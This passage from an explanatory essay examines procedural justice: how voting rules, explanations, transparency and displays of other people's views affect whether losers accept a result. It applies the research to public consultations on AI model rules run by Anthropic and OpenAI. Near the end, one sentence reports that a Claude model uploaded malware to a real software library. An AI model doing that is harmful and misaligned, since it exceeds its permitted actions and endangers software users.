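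The same study found that the way a jury organized its discussion could change the verdict, for reasons similar to those in the hundred-voter election. Suppose a defendant is liable only if he was careless and his carelessness caused the harm. One juror believes both, a second believes only that he was careless, and a third believes only that his conduct caused the harm. If they vote on each point separately, both pass two to one and he is liable. If they vote on the verdict, they clear him two to one. Consistent with this, juries that discussed the elements separately found the defendant liable more often than juries that discussed the verdict as a whole. When any one element was enough for liability, the pattern reversed. Voice, neutrality and respect give no reason to prefer either method.

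Most of this research relies on asking people how they feel about a decision. A tougher measure would be whether a group keeps a rule when it is free to drop it. *The transmission of norms regarding group decision rules* describes a way to observe this. Actors got some laboratory groups to decide by majority and others to let the most senior member decide. The groups then chose among fictitious job applicants while new members gradually replaced the old ones, and the researchers tracked whether each group kept its rule. The same method could compare plurality with a Borda count.

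### A scorecard

| Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence, or the test that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer ballots that let them set priorities | Confirmed for people who can compare ballots | Students in Zurich preferred rankings and points; people who used only one ballot were happiest with a simple one |
| The more options a voter can mark, the fairer the ballot seems | Refuted | Students liked unlimited approval least |
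| People favor a count they can easily understand and check | Refuted where people trust the organizer | Students found equal shares harder to understand but fairer; a test among distrustful voters is missing |
| A rule that shares out the budget seems fairer | Confirmed, though people may be judging the results | Aarau and Zurich; a comparison with equal numbers of winning projects is missing |
| Smaller groups feel more respected under such a rule | Untested | A survey of how minorities judge their standing before and after a change of rule |
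| The decision rule affects members' reactions even if the result is the same | Confirmed for majority and unanimity | Mock juries; no comparable test of plurality, instant runoff and Borda |
| People reject a rule that someone chose after seeing the ballots | Untested | An experiment that varies only when the organizer announces the rule |
| Losers accept the same result more readily after a more expressive ballot or a proportional count | Untested | Random assignment of ballots and rules, with the outcome held constant and acceptance measured among losers |

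## Does showing and explaining how the result was reached help those who lost?

Once a group has voted, the organizer can't give anyone more of a say, but she can still choose what to tell the losers. After the class gives its money to the charity, the teacher could show the tally and what students on each side said, or give reasons for the result. She could also show that somebody considered the losing side's arguments, for instance by answering them.

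Procedural justice theory suggests that showing and explaining a result can help the losers in three ways. A tally lets them check that the teacher counted honestly. Reasons give them the justification that, according to Folger, people need to avoid resenting a result they dislike. An answer to their arguments counters the suspicion that the discussion was only for show. In practice the three overlap, and many experiments change more than one at once.

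Reasons are hardest to give when a decision was made by vote. A council that closes a school can explain why, but a class of 25 students may have 25 sets of reasons for how they voted, some of them conflicting, so "most of you wanted it" may be the only reason the teacher can honestly give.

### Politicians who listen and explain

Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2017), in *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, asked 975 Swedes to imagine that politicians were about to make it easier for people from other countries to stay in Sweden permanently. Participants said what they thought of the proposal and what they believed most citizens thought. They then read one of three accounts:

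- There was no significant public debate before the decision.
- The media covered a public debate and frequent opinion polls, and the politicians said they had followed the debate closely (listening).
- The politicians did all this and also explained in the debate why they thought the way they did (listening and explaining).

The politicians then either went ahead with the proposal or dropped it, at random. The researchers counted the decision as following majority opinion if it matched what a participant believed most citizens wanted. The table shows how much each factor raised participants' ratings on scales from 0 to 10, holding the other factors constant.

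| | Seeing the politicians as responsive | Willingness to comply | Satisfaction with the decision | Trust in the politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Listening and explaining | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 (not significant) | 1.3 |
| Following majority opinion | 1.1 | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Getting the preferred decision | 1.2 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

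According to these estimates, a person who disliked the decision would rate her willingness to comply at about 4.5 if there had been no debate and 5.7 if the politicians had listened. A person who liked the decision would rate it at 7.5 even without a debate. Listening therefore closed about 40% of the gap between losers and winners. In the other Swedish experiments, the typical change in procedure had about a third as large an effect. One likely reason for the difference is that the alternative here was worse, since many people expect a democracy to hold a real debate before politicians settle a divisive question. Participants may also have valued the debate itself, whether or not the politicians had followed it.

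Following majority opinion did not increase acceptance once the researchers took account of what participants themselves wanted. Before that adjustment, it seemed to raise willingness to comply by 1.4 points. People tended to assume that most citizens agreed with them, so a decision that followed the majority was usually one they liked. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that losers will accept a result because the majority has a right to decide. But a vote differs somewhat from politicians following the polls, because the losers have taken part and can see the count.

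Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that listening and explaining both work better than following the majority, but their evidence is weaker for explaining. No politician in the experiment explained without also listening, and adding an explanation made no clear difference to compliance or trust. Participants read only that the politicians had given reasons, not what the reasons were. An actual explanation could do better, or worse if it was a bad one. In a 2015 experiment they cite, US senators who gave a tailored explanation for a controversial vote won more support from constituents who disagreed with it. But that experiment measured support for the senator, which is often easier to win than acceptance of the decision.

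### Why losers doubt that anyone listened

In the immigration experiment, people who got the decision they wanted saw the politicians as 1.2 points more responsive than people who didn't, even though the text stated plainly whether the politicians had listened. Because real politics leaves more room for doubt about whether politicians listened, Esaiasson and colleagues also followed a dispute in a Swedish municipality of 34,000 people, which they call Suburbia. After the 2010 local election, the governing majority proposed to save money by reorganizing the schools, which would have affected nearly 700 children. After months of protest, it settled on a compromise that spared the schools of about half the protesters.

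The researchers surveyed 214 protesting parents before and after the decision. Beforehand, 95% disliked the proposal. Afterward, 47% were satisfied with the new policy. All the parents had dealt with the same politicians over the same months. Yet among parents who had rated the politicians' responsiveness similarly before the decision, those satisfied with the policy rated it 1.7 points higher afterward, on a 10-point scale, than those who were dissatisfied. Satisfaction with local democracy also rose among the satisfied parents but hardly changed among the rest.

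To protect the parents' privacy, the researchers didn't record whose school had stayed open, so they used satisfaction with the policy as a stand-in for winning. But some parents may have been satisfied because they felt the politicians had listened. In the immigration experiment, chance decided whether the proposal went ahead, and winners still saw more responsiveness, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

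The politicians in Suburbia had conceded about half of what the protesters wanted, which is more than many consultations achieve. If losers overlook even that, a general assurance that "we have heard your concerns" probably won't persuade them. A specific reply may be harder to dismiss, such as a list of the main objections in which the council says which ones changed its plan and why the others didn't. Neither of the two studies tested this.

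### How much should an organizer reveal?

An organizer can also let people see the process and judge it for themselves. Jenny de Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* reports an experiment with 1,099 participants on how openness affects people's views of political decisions. Those who thought the decision-making was transparent also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But their impression of transparency came largely from cues, such as statements by outside sources, and much less from how open the process really was. So a losing voter might be more reassured by a newspaper report that the count was open than by the chance to inspect the ballots.

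More transparency doesn't always make a decision more acceptable. De Fine Licht's thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box*, concludes that transparency consisting mainly of justifications for a decision can improve perceived legitimacy as much as more demanding kinds, or more. The effect also depends on the subject of the decision. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) describes an experiment in which participants accepted the closing of a library after a highly transparent process, even if they disagreed with the decision. When the decision was a trade-off between two traffic safety measures, high transparency made people more willing to protest. They were less likely to protest if officials only gave a rationale afterward.

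De Fine Licht sees a risk in being open about decisions that weigh human life or health against money. An open discussion of road safety may show officials putting a price on lives, which many people consider immoral, while a short rationale can leave the price out. If this is what happened, people accepted the decision more because they knew less about it. An organizer who wants acceptance could then have reason to disclose less, even though people would understand the decision less well.

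A fourth study from the same research group used vignettes about decisions in schools. According to the Living Library's *When does transparency generate legitimacy*, the study concluded that transparency can make people more accepting of a procedure, but that it is naive to expect this reliably.

### Explaining a count

Voters may need an explanation of the counting rule as well as the decision. In Aarau, describing the method of equal shares raised support for it by only about five percentage points, but residents had already seen a list of winning projects that most of them liked. An explanation could matter more to people who see only that their option lost.

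In the earlier election with a hundred voters, three counting rules picked three different winners. An organizer could defend each result with a true and simple explanation:

- Under plurality, A won because more people put it first than any other option.
- Under instant runoff, C won because, once B was out, 60 of the 100 voters preferred C to A.
- Under the Borda count, B won because it had the highest average place in the voters' rankings.

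The organizer could add that B would also beat either rival in a two-way vote, A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, although a Borda winner doesn't always do so. But a supporter of A could follow every step and still ask why first places should count for so little. Explaining how a rule produced a result doesn't explain why the group should use that rule, which is often what the losers dispute.

Computer scientists have started to produce such explanations automatically. A group's choice is often not what some participants most wanted. In *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) aim to justify the choice so that those participants become more satisfied with it and more accepting of it. One method is to ask a crowd of people for arguments and pick the most convincing. The paper proposes an automatic method instead.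 If arguments are picked for how convincing they are, the one chosen may not be the most accurate account of how the result came about.

An accurate explanation may be too long to read. One way to explain a result is to derive it step by step from principles that most voters would accept, such as treating all voters alike. *Explainable Voting* (Peters, Procaccia and colleagues, 2020) proves that a Borda count result can be explained in a number of steps that grows no faster than the square of the number of options, and that in general much shorter explanations are impossible. Doubling the number of options can therefore make the explanation about four times as long. Voters may manage to read such an explanation for a choice among three class activities, but probably not for a list of 33 projects.

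Kang, Han and Xia (*Learning to Explain Voting Rules*, 2023) try to keep explanations short by using decision trees, which lead the reader to the winner through a series of simple questions about the ballots. They trained small, readable trees to imitate complicated voting rules with high accuracy. But a tree that isn't perfectly accurate will occasionally point to an option that didn't win. A losing voter who already suspects the organizer could take this as proof that the count was wrong.

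### Explaining a division and letting people change it

*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compares explaining a result to people with letting them change it. In the laboratory study, 71 people in 23 small groups divided goods among themselves with Spliddit, a website whose algorithms aim for fair divisions. The researchers explained in what sense the algorithm's divisions are fair and showed each group a table of what its members had asked for and received. The group could then discuss the division and change it.

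Explaining the algorithm's rules did not by itself make the division seem fairer. The table raised perceived fairness in some cases and lowered it in others. Only the chance to change the division raised perceived fairness in all cases.

An accurate explanation can make someone less satisfied with a result. In a made-up example, two roommates each divide 100 points among pieces of furniture to show how much they want each piece. An algorithm gives one roommate pieces that she valued at 80 points in total and the other pieces that he valued at 55. Neither would rather have the other's share, so the division is fair by a common definition. He may be content with it until he sees both totals and learns how much better she did.

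The success of group control is harder to interpret because people could change the division to one they liked better, so the outcome may have improved along with the procedure. Lee and colleagues also found that adjusting the goods helped people see the limits of any division. Trying and failing to find a better arrangement teaches people more than an explanation could. A class could give the losers of a vote a similar experience by asking them to propose a split of the money that more students would support. But the study measured perceived fairness, not acceptance, and a group usually can't keep reopening a vote until everyone is content.

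*Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* (2023) found that explanations made people feel better informed, whereas a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Both contributed to how fair people thought the decision was overall. The decisions were made by algorithms, not by vote, but the findings suggest that an organizer who only explains a result shouldn't expect the same benefit as one who lets people challenge it.

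### Hearing from the other side

Instead of explaining a rule, an organizer could let the losers hear from the people who disagreed with them. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested this in an experiment with 181 people in the United States, whom they recruited online. Everyone voted on three proposals:

- to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour
- to have companies strongly prioritize hiring domestically over hiring foreign applicants
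- to use race and gender in hiring decisions to combat inequality

The experiment compared four groups of 42 to 48 people, who had an earlier interview, a display of other people's views, both or neither. In the interview, an AI spent 45 minutes asking participants aloud about their lives, their work and their views on these topics. Participants saw the display, which was interactive, after voting.

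The display showed each interviewed person as a small figure, positioned from left to right by how strongly the person was estimated to support the proposal. A language model made these estimates from the interviews, and it correctly predicted which side people were on 82% of the time. Participants could click on a figure to read about the person's life and hear parts of the interview in the person's own voice. They had to open three profiles, one with low support, one with medium and one with high. On average they opened about four and listened for six minutes.

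Finally, everyone learned that the majority had decided against them. Fulay and colleagues simulated the decisions and always showed participants the opposite of what they had voted for. Because every participant was told they had lost, the experiment directly tests how losers react, but it can't show whether the display helps them more than it would help winners.

The table compares three of the groups with people who had neither the interview nor the display. The differences are calculated from the researchers' estimates and expressed in standard deviations.

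| | Interview only | Display only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the process | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Understanding of how the decisions came about | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Feeling heard | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Willingness to adhere to the decisions | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The display alone clearly raised trust and understanding. It had a weaker effect on willingness to adhere, the measure closest to decision acceptance. The interview made people feel heard but had no significant effect on most other measures, including trust and adherence.

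Participants who saw the display also had more respect for the others and found their views more rational. They did not significantly change their own views on the policies, so the greater trust does not seem to come from persuasion. They also did not become more curious about the others or more willing to talk to them.

### How certain are these effects?

Fulay and colleagues report 90% intervals, which would contain the true effect in about 90% of repeated experiments. Most researchers use 95% intervals, which are wider. For the display's effect on willingness to adhere, the 90% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64 and so excludes zero. The 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.70. Because this wider interval includes zero and the *p*-value is .06, it is uncertain whether the display had an effect.

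The researchers examined 18 broad measures, which adds to the doubt. Even if the display had no effect, one or two would be expected to pass the 90% standard by chance. The effects on trust and understanding are strong enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but the effect on adherence is not.

The answers to individual questions are inconclusive. The display raised agreement by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale for a statement about being willing to abide by the specific decisions, but by only 0.14 points for "Even if I disagreed with certain proposal decisions, I would still adhere to them." Since every decision had gone against the participants, the two statements should have meant much the same to them. Neither effect was significant at the 5% level once the researchers adjusted for the number of questions.

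The interview raised agreement with "I felt heard during this process" by two points, one of the largest effects in the experiment, but hardly changed willingness to adhere to the decision. Most theories of voice would predict that losers who feel so much more heard will also accept the decision more readily. Perhaps they felt heard by the interviewer but not by the voters. One participant who had the interview but not the display said they wouldn't feel heard if a proposal failed.

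### Does telling your story make losing harder?

The last column of the table contains a surprise, since people who had both the interview and the display trusted the process less than those who had only the display. The estimates for trust have the same form as the earlier equation for procedure and outcome:

trust = *a* + 0.19I + 0.71D − 0.53ID

I is 1 for people who had the interview and D is 1 for people who saw the display. The display raised trust by 0.71 among people who had contributed only a vote, but by only 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18 among those who had also had the interview.

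Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and reacted more negatively when the decision went against them. This resembles the frustration people can feel when they speak and nothing changes. The display may have made their reaction worse by showing their own story next to a result that went the other way. Some also doubted that anyone had looked at their profile.

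The difference may instead come from how the researchers recruited the groups. They invited the people they had interviewed back a week later, but recruited new people for the groups without an interview. Those who came back had already shown more commitment than the newcomers, and may have differed in other ways that the statistical controls didn't capture. The size of the difference is also very uncertain (90% interval from −0.95 to −0.11), because each group had fewer than 50 people.

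### Views chosen to fit the result

A display that contradicted the announced result would have made people suspicious. Fulay and colleagues therefore selected the profiles so that the crowd appeared to lean the same way as the decision. They gave each profile a weight *w*, which set its chance of inclusion, and looked for the weights that

minimize Σ(*w* − 1/*n*)², subject to Σ*w* = 1 and Σ*ws* = target

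Here *n* is the number of profiles and *s* is each person's estimated support from 0 to 100. The formula keeps the weights as equal as it can while moving the average to the target. With three profiles at 20, 50 and 80 and a target of 35, for example, the weights would be about 58%, 33% and 8%. The researchers aimed for an average of 25 when a proposal failed and 75 when it passed. They couldn't get that far with the people they had interviewed, but they got each average onto the right side of 50:

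| Proposal | Average support shown to its supporters, who learned that it had failed | Average support shown to its opponents, who learned that it had passed |
|---|---|---|
| $30 minimum wage | 41 | 63 |
| Domestic hiring first | 44 | 68 |
| Race and gender in hiring | 32 | 55 |

The voices were real, but people who voted differently saw different crowds. This is a reasonable way to simulate a defeat, since the crowd would usually lean toward the winning side after a real vote. But it affects what can be concluded from the experiment about why the display worked. People without the display learned that a majority had voted against them but saw no sign of that majority, and some called the process rigged or wondered whether the other participants existed. People with the display saw a crowd that appeared to confirm the result.

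Much of the gain in trust could therefore have come from the tally and not from the life stories, in which case a simple bar chart might have done almost as well. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the display's parts. A further experiment could show some losers only the distribution of support, others only the stories, and others a reasoned reply to their own comments. Such a reply would address the objection of one participant who had seen everything and still said that "because the majority of people supported this" isn't a reason.

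The display raised agreement with the statement "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process" by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, even though the researchers had fixed every result in advance. This was its largest effect on any question about trust.

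## What follows for public input on how AI systems should behave?

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and two have each sought input on the content from about a thousand people. Procedural justice is part of the reason. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) suggest that people who disagree about the right principles for an AI may still be happy with the result of a fair process, which would be an instance of the fair process effect.

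### A thousand Americans pick rules for a chatbot

Huang and colleagues describe an experiment by Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an outside partner. Anthropic trained Claude partly with a "constitution", a list of principles in plain English. In this method, a model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training then favors answers of that kind. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution themselves. For the experiment, members of the public supplied the principles:

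1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. To qualify, people had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.
2. On the online platform Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes they could add statements of their own.
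3. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, repetitive, irrelevant or technically infeasible. This cut the number from 1,127 to 275.
4. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. The researchers kept the statements with the most support across both groups.
5. The researchers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained a small model on them.

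Huang and colleagues call the rule in the fourth step group-aware consensus. With two groups, a statement's score is:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 95% of one group and 50% of the other support a statement, it scores only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50), however large the first group is. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting cutoff was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

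*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even when its user disagreed with them. The cutoff requires far more than a majority and gives the smaller group something close to a veto. But a weaker version of the objection holds, since a principle can apply to everyone even if about 15% of each group doesn't agree with it.

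The veto also has a drawback. The two groups disagreed about whether an AI should prioritize the common good or individual liberty, so neither statement made it into the constitution. The model still has to answer questions in which the two conflict, and the rest of its training then shapes the answer. As with a unanimity rule, disagreement favors whoever controls the default, in this case the company.

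Most statements failed before the consensus rule applied to them. Moderation eliminated 852 of the 1,127, or three-quarters. Many were duplicates or nonsense, but Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that some removals were judgment calls, such as a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. Participants also saw only part of the list. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, so a typical participant judged no more than about a seventh of the 275 statements that remained. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, but that matches the number of votes per statement.)

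Participants read in the instructions that the researchers would use the rules to train a chatbot. Afterward, Anthropic published the finished list as *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), along with the votes, the code and an unusually frank account of its own choices. For instance, Anthropic was unsure whether it should have removed duplicates, since keeping them might have better preserved majority opinion. A participant could search this material for traces of her own statement, but that isn't the same as getting a reply to it.

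### A thousand people rank answers for OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a less direct process. The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how its models, including those behind ChatGPT, should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained the rankings. Participants also wrote their own criteria for judging the answers.

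A language model then ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. Random rankings would agree about half the time if OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, but that rate could differ under another measure. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

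OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed issues the automated method missed, such as how an AI model should respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

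OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that a participant looking at a single conversation might not consider, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It published the data and an account of these decisions but did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

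OpenAI was also less likely to adopt a change to a rule the higher that rule stood in the Model Spec's hierarchy. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users guide the model within both. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users can't override. OpenAI may have good reasons for this, since some of these rules protect other people. But these rules also most resemble a collective decision. Someone who dislikes an ordinary default can often ask the model to behave differently, so she has less need for a say in setting it.

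### Who writes the rules now?

Anthropic replaced its constitution in January 2026. The new one, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers. The reviewers numbered more than a dozen and included a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Anthropic calls the document the final authority on how Claude should behave, and says publishing it lets people give useful feedback. One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic doesn't claim its constitution flows "from the governed".

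OpenAI released its latest revision of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganizes the document around five values, and the company invited the public to comment on these values and the trade-offs between them. An open invitation reaches people whom a sample of a thousand leaves out, but those who comment may hear nothing back.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, concludes that companies have explored democratic ways of choosing AI values but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. OpenAI's 2025 process is a partial exception, because it led the company to change its Model Spec. OpenAI also says it is investing in collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback. But in each case, company staff or their research partners had the last word.

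### How do the processes compare?

Procedural justice theory suggests some strengths and weaknesses:

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment | Open invitation to comment (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Direct: people propose rules and vote on them | Indirect: people rank answers, and OpenAI infers the rules | Anyone can comment |
| Neutrality | An outside group moderates by criteria set in advance, but researchers choose the cutoff | OpenAI selects the prompts and judges the proposals | OpenAI judges the comments |
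| Respect | Every participant has an equal chance to state views and vote, but people new to AI can't take part | People can explain their views in their native language, but must read English | Depends on how OpenAI responds |
| Visible consideration | Public record of votes and judgment calls | Public account of what OpenAI did and didn't adopt | General promise to learn from comments |
| Losers' acceptance | Not among the published tests | Not measured for the final proposals | No published measure |

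Huang and colleagues tested the resulting model's skills, social bias, political leanings, helpfulness and harmfulness, but not whether people who had voted against a principle were willing to accept it. They argue that low polarization makes it less likely that any subgroup will reject the result. The median statement scored 0.25 on their polarization index, which runs from 0 (everyone on the same side) to 1 (an even split).

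However, low polarization may only mean that participants voted on general principles rather than specific cases. Hardly anyone objects to a rule that an AI should be respectful, but people disagree about how it should respond to a joke about somebody's religion. Huang and colleagues note that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to implement it.

OpenAI's participants did judge specific cases, but the company concentrated on the preferences they shared and left their disagreements for later research. Both processes therefore set aside the questions on which the most people would have lost. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it provides little evidence about whether a fair process can lead people to accept an AI rule they dislike.

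### What changes when a company asks the public?

Most research on the acceptance of decisions concerns courts, workplaces, governments and school classes. A company that asks the public how its AI should behave differs from these in at least four ways. The predictions below are inferences from research in other settings.

The company chooses the questions, makes the decision, and has a commercial interest in the answers. Swedish students valued having a say only when they thought the authority was unbiased, and a fair procedure helped mainly those rejected job applicants who trusted the manager. If the same is true here, a consultation will increase acceptance most among people who already trust the company. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than industry or the federal government to set guardrails for AI.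 An independent organizer should therefore win more acceptance than the company's own staff, especially among critics.

Who chooses the questions could be a bigger problem than who counts the votes. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) identifies many points at which the public could have a say, including whether to build a system, which data to train it on and whether to release it. The two processes asked only how a chatbot should behave. Someone who thinks the company shouldn't release the chatbot had no way to vote for that, and a vote on how it behaves is unlikely to make her feel heard.

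Almost everyone affected by the rules took no part in choosing them. Their reaction can depend only on what they hear about the process, not on having spoken or on how an organizer treated them. In the Dutch and Irish experiments, citizen forums made decisions seem fairer to people who hadn't attended, but in Ireland this happened mostly when the authorities followed the forum's advice. Visibly acting on what participants said will therefore probably do more for everyone else's acceptance than doubling the number of participants.

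People who use the same chatbot may also have no group in common that matters to them. Being a ChatGPT user is probably a weaker identity than belonging to a school class, so the relational model predicts that respect will matter less and the rule itself more. A national process might do better than a worldwide one, because it can appeal to citizenship. But in the group decisions Leung and colleagues studied, people who identified more strongly gave less weight to the procedure, so the theory doesn't make a clear prediction about identity.

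Finally, a rule's effect is hard to see. A class that votes for a trip either goes or doesn't, but a principle is one of many influences on a model. Anthropic trained its two experimental models on the same prompts, one with the public's constitution and one with its own, and later recognized that some of the public's principles might not have been relevant to any of the prompts. People who compared the two models in conversation found them about equally helpful. Models can also break rules that everyone agrees on. The Harvard Gazette reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a real software library, which arguably violated one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions.

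This could make losing easier or harder to accept. If users never notice the rule they opposed, they may not mind it much. But winners may not notice their victory either, and one well-publicized violation could convince both sides that the consultation was for show. Because people can't easily check whether the rule is being followed, their judgment will probably depend heavily on outside reports, as it did in de Fine Licht's experiment on transparency.

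The theory is probably least useful on subjects where people have strong moral convictions. Political speech and sexual content were among the areas where OpenAI's participants disagreed most with the Model Spec. Skitka's research suggests that people who see such questions as matters of right and wrong will often not accept an answer they think is wrong, even if an excellent procedure produced it.

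### Four recommendations, from stronger to weaker evidence

1. Guard against bias before improving anything else. When organizers in Sweden overrode a class vote, students became clearly less willing to accept the result, and tampering with an online vote reduced compliance by 11 percentage points. Both findings come from randomized experiments, though about ordinary votes and not about AI. An organizer can apply them by giving moderation to an outside group and by fixing the counting rule and the cutoff before anyone votes. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the median statement scored 0.70 and the cutoff was 0.723, so a slightly lower cutoff could have admitted many more statements. They don't appear to have used this discretion to favor any view, but a suspicious participant has only their word for it.

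2. Report what happened to people's input. In a Swedish experiment, people were more willing to comply with politicians who had followed the public debate, even if they disliked the decision. It is less certain that giving reasons adds to this. A company could list the main objections to each rule and state whether each one changed the rule, and if not, why not. Nobody in the studies discussed here tested such a detailed reply.

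3. Don't expect voice alone to win over losers. Discussions in Swedish classes had almost no effect on acceptance, and the long AI interviews in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues made people feel heard without making them clearly more willing to adhere to the decisions. These experiments were small, so they don't rule out a modest benefit. A company might still want to consult people because they know things that its staff don't.

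4. Choose the counting rule partly by how many people it leaves with nothing. The evidence for this is weakest, because the budget experiments in Switzerland didn't separate people's reactions to the rule from their reactions to the list of winners.

The last recommendation is also the hardest to apply to AI. In a budget vote, a minority can have its board games without forcing anyone to play. A rule for a chatbot applies to everyone who uses it. Suppose that 60 people in group A and 40 in group B vote on four principles:

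| Principle | Agree in A | Agree in B | Group-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put individual liberty first | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Never censor offensive speech | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the common good first | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Always present both sides | 33 | 22 | 0.30 |

An organizer could choose among them in at least three ways:

| Method | Principles chosen | People who supported none of them | People bound by one they didn't support |
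|---|---|---|---|
| The two with the most votes | Liberty, offensive speech | 40, all in group B | 40 |
| One for each group | Liberty, common good | 0 | 100 |
| Any with a score above 0.25 | Both sides | 45, of whom 27 are in A and 18 in B | 45 |

Adopting a principle from each group gives everyone something, but it also binds everyone to a principle they didn't support, and the two principles contradict each other. Group-aware consensus leaves slightly more people with nothing than the simple count does, but the losers come from both groups in proportion, so no group loses as a bloc. That may matter more than the total number of losers if the same people will vote again.

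Having more than one set of rules could further reduce the number of losers. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three constitutions, and that AI companies adopt one of them if they want federal contracts. Council members would train for three months and serve for two years. This would also take the final choice away from the companies. OpenAI, too, has raised the possibility of several sets of defaults. But rules that protect third parties can't vary in this way, because a person who doesn't want chatbots to help write malware gains nothing from a version that refuses if her neighbor can choose one that will help.

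### Can a fair procedure manipulate people?

In a 2005 review, the psychologist and legal scholar Robert MacCoun described procedural fairness as a double-edged sword. If good treatment makes people accept bad results, an authority can offer good treatment instead of better results, and the stronger this effect is, the greater the risk. An AI company could hold a friendly consultation, ignore what people said and face less opposition than if it had never asked, even from people with good reason to object.

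One objection is that procedure affects acceptance too little for public input to win support for unpopular rules. In the Swedish experiments, getting the preferred outcome typically raised acceptance almost nine times as much as a change of procedure did. On this view, a company would gain more acceptance by changing an unpopular rule than by changing how it decides on the rule.

This is reassuring about acceptance but not about trust, which procedures tend to affect more. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, seeing other people's views made losing voters trust the legitimacy of votes whose results the researchers had fixed in advance. A company may not need anyone to accept a particular rule if the consultation improves its reputation or weakens demands for regulation.

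Small effects can also matter when they reach many people. Suppose that half of the people who dislike a rule are willing to accept it, and that a reassuring message raises acceptance by a tenth of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a normal distribution, the message raises that share to about 54%, which is 400,000 more people among ten million opponents. The same arithmetic applies to an honest company that wants to reassure people for good reasons.

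Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that fair procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify its power to make them. Abiri's example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about what people may post on the company's platforms. The Board can justify how Meta moderates speech, but not how much control Meta has over it. Abiri therefore wants lawmakers to place important AI rules in institutions that the public already recognizes, and to guarantee people an impartial review.

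MacCoun worries that a company's procedures will persuade people too easily, while Abiri expects them to persuade too little. Both may be right about different people, since someone who trusts the company is easier to reassure than someone who denies its right to decide. In either case, participants need a way to tell a real consultation from a staged one. An outside auditor could confirm beforehand that the company has not already decided, and afterward that the input affected the decision or that the company gave its real reasons for rejecting the input.

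### An experiment with the losers

Researchers could test much of this without deceiving anyone. Participants would vote on contested principles for a chatbot, such as whether it should share an opinion on abortion when asked. They would see examples of how each principle changes the chatbot's answers, which would make the stakes clearer than a general statement would. Everyone would then spend a month using a chatbot that follows the results.

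The researchers would randomly assign each participant's chatbot one of two counting rules, a simple majority or group-aware consensus with a cutoff low enough for some contested principles to pass. With two groups, a principle that 60% of each group supports would pass a cutoff of 0.3, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The analysis would cover only principles that pass under both rules, so participants who opposed a principle would face the same result, and only the rule used to reach it would differ.

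Participants would also receive one of three accounts at random:

- the result alone
- the result and a general assurance that the organizers had considered everyone's views
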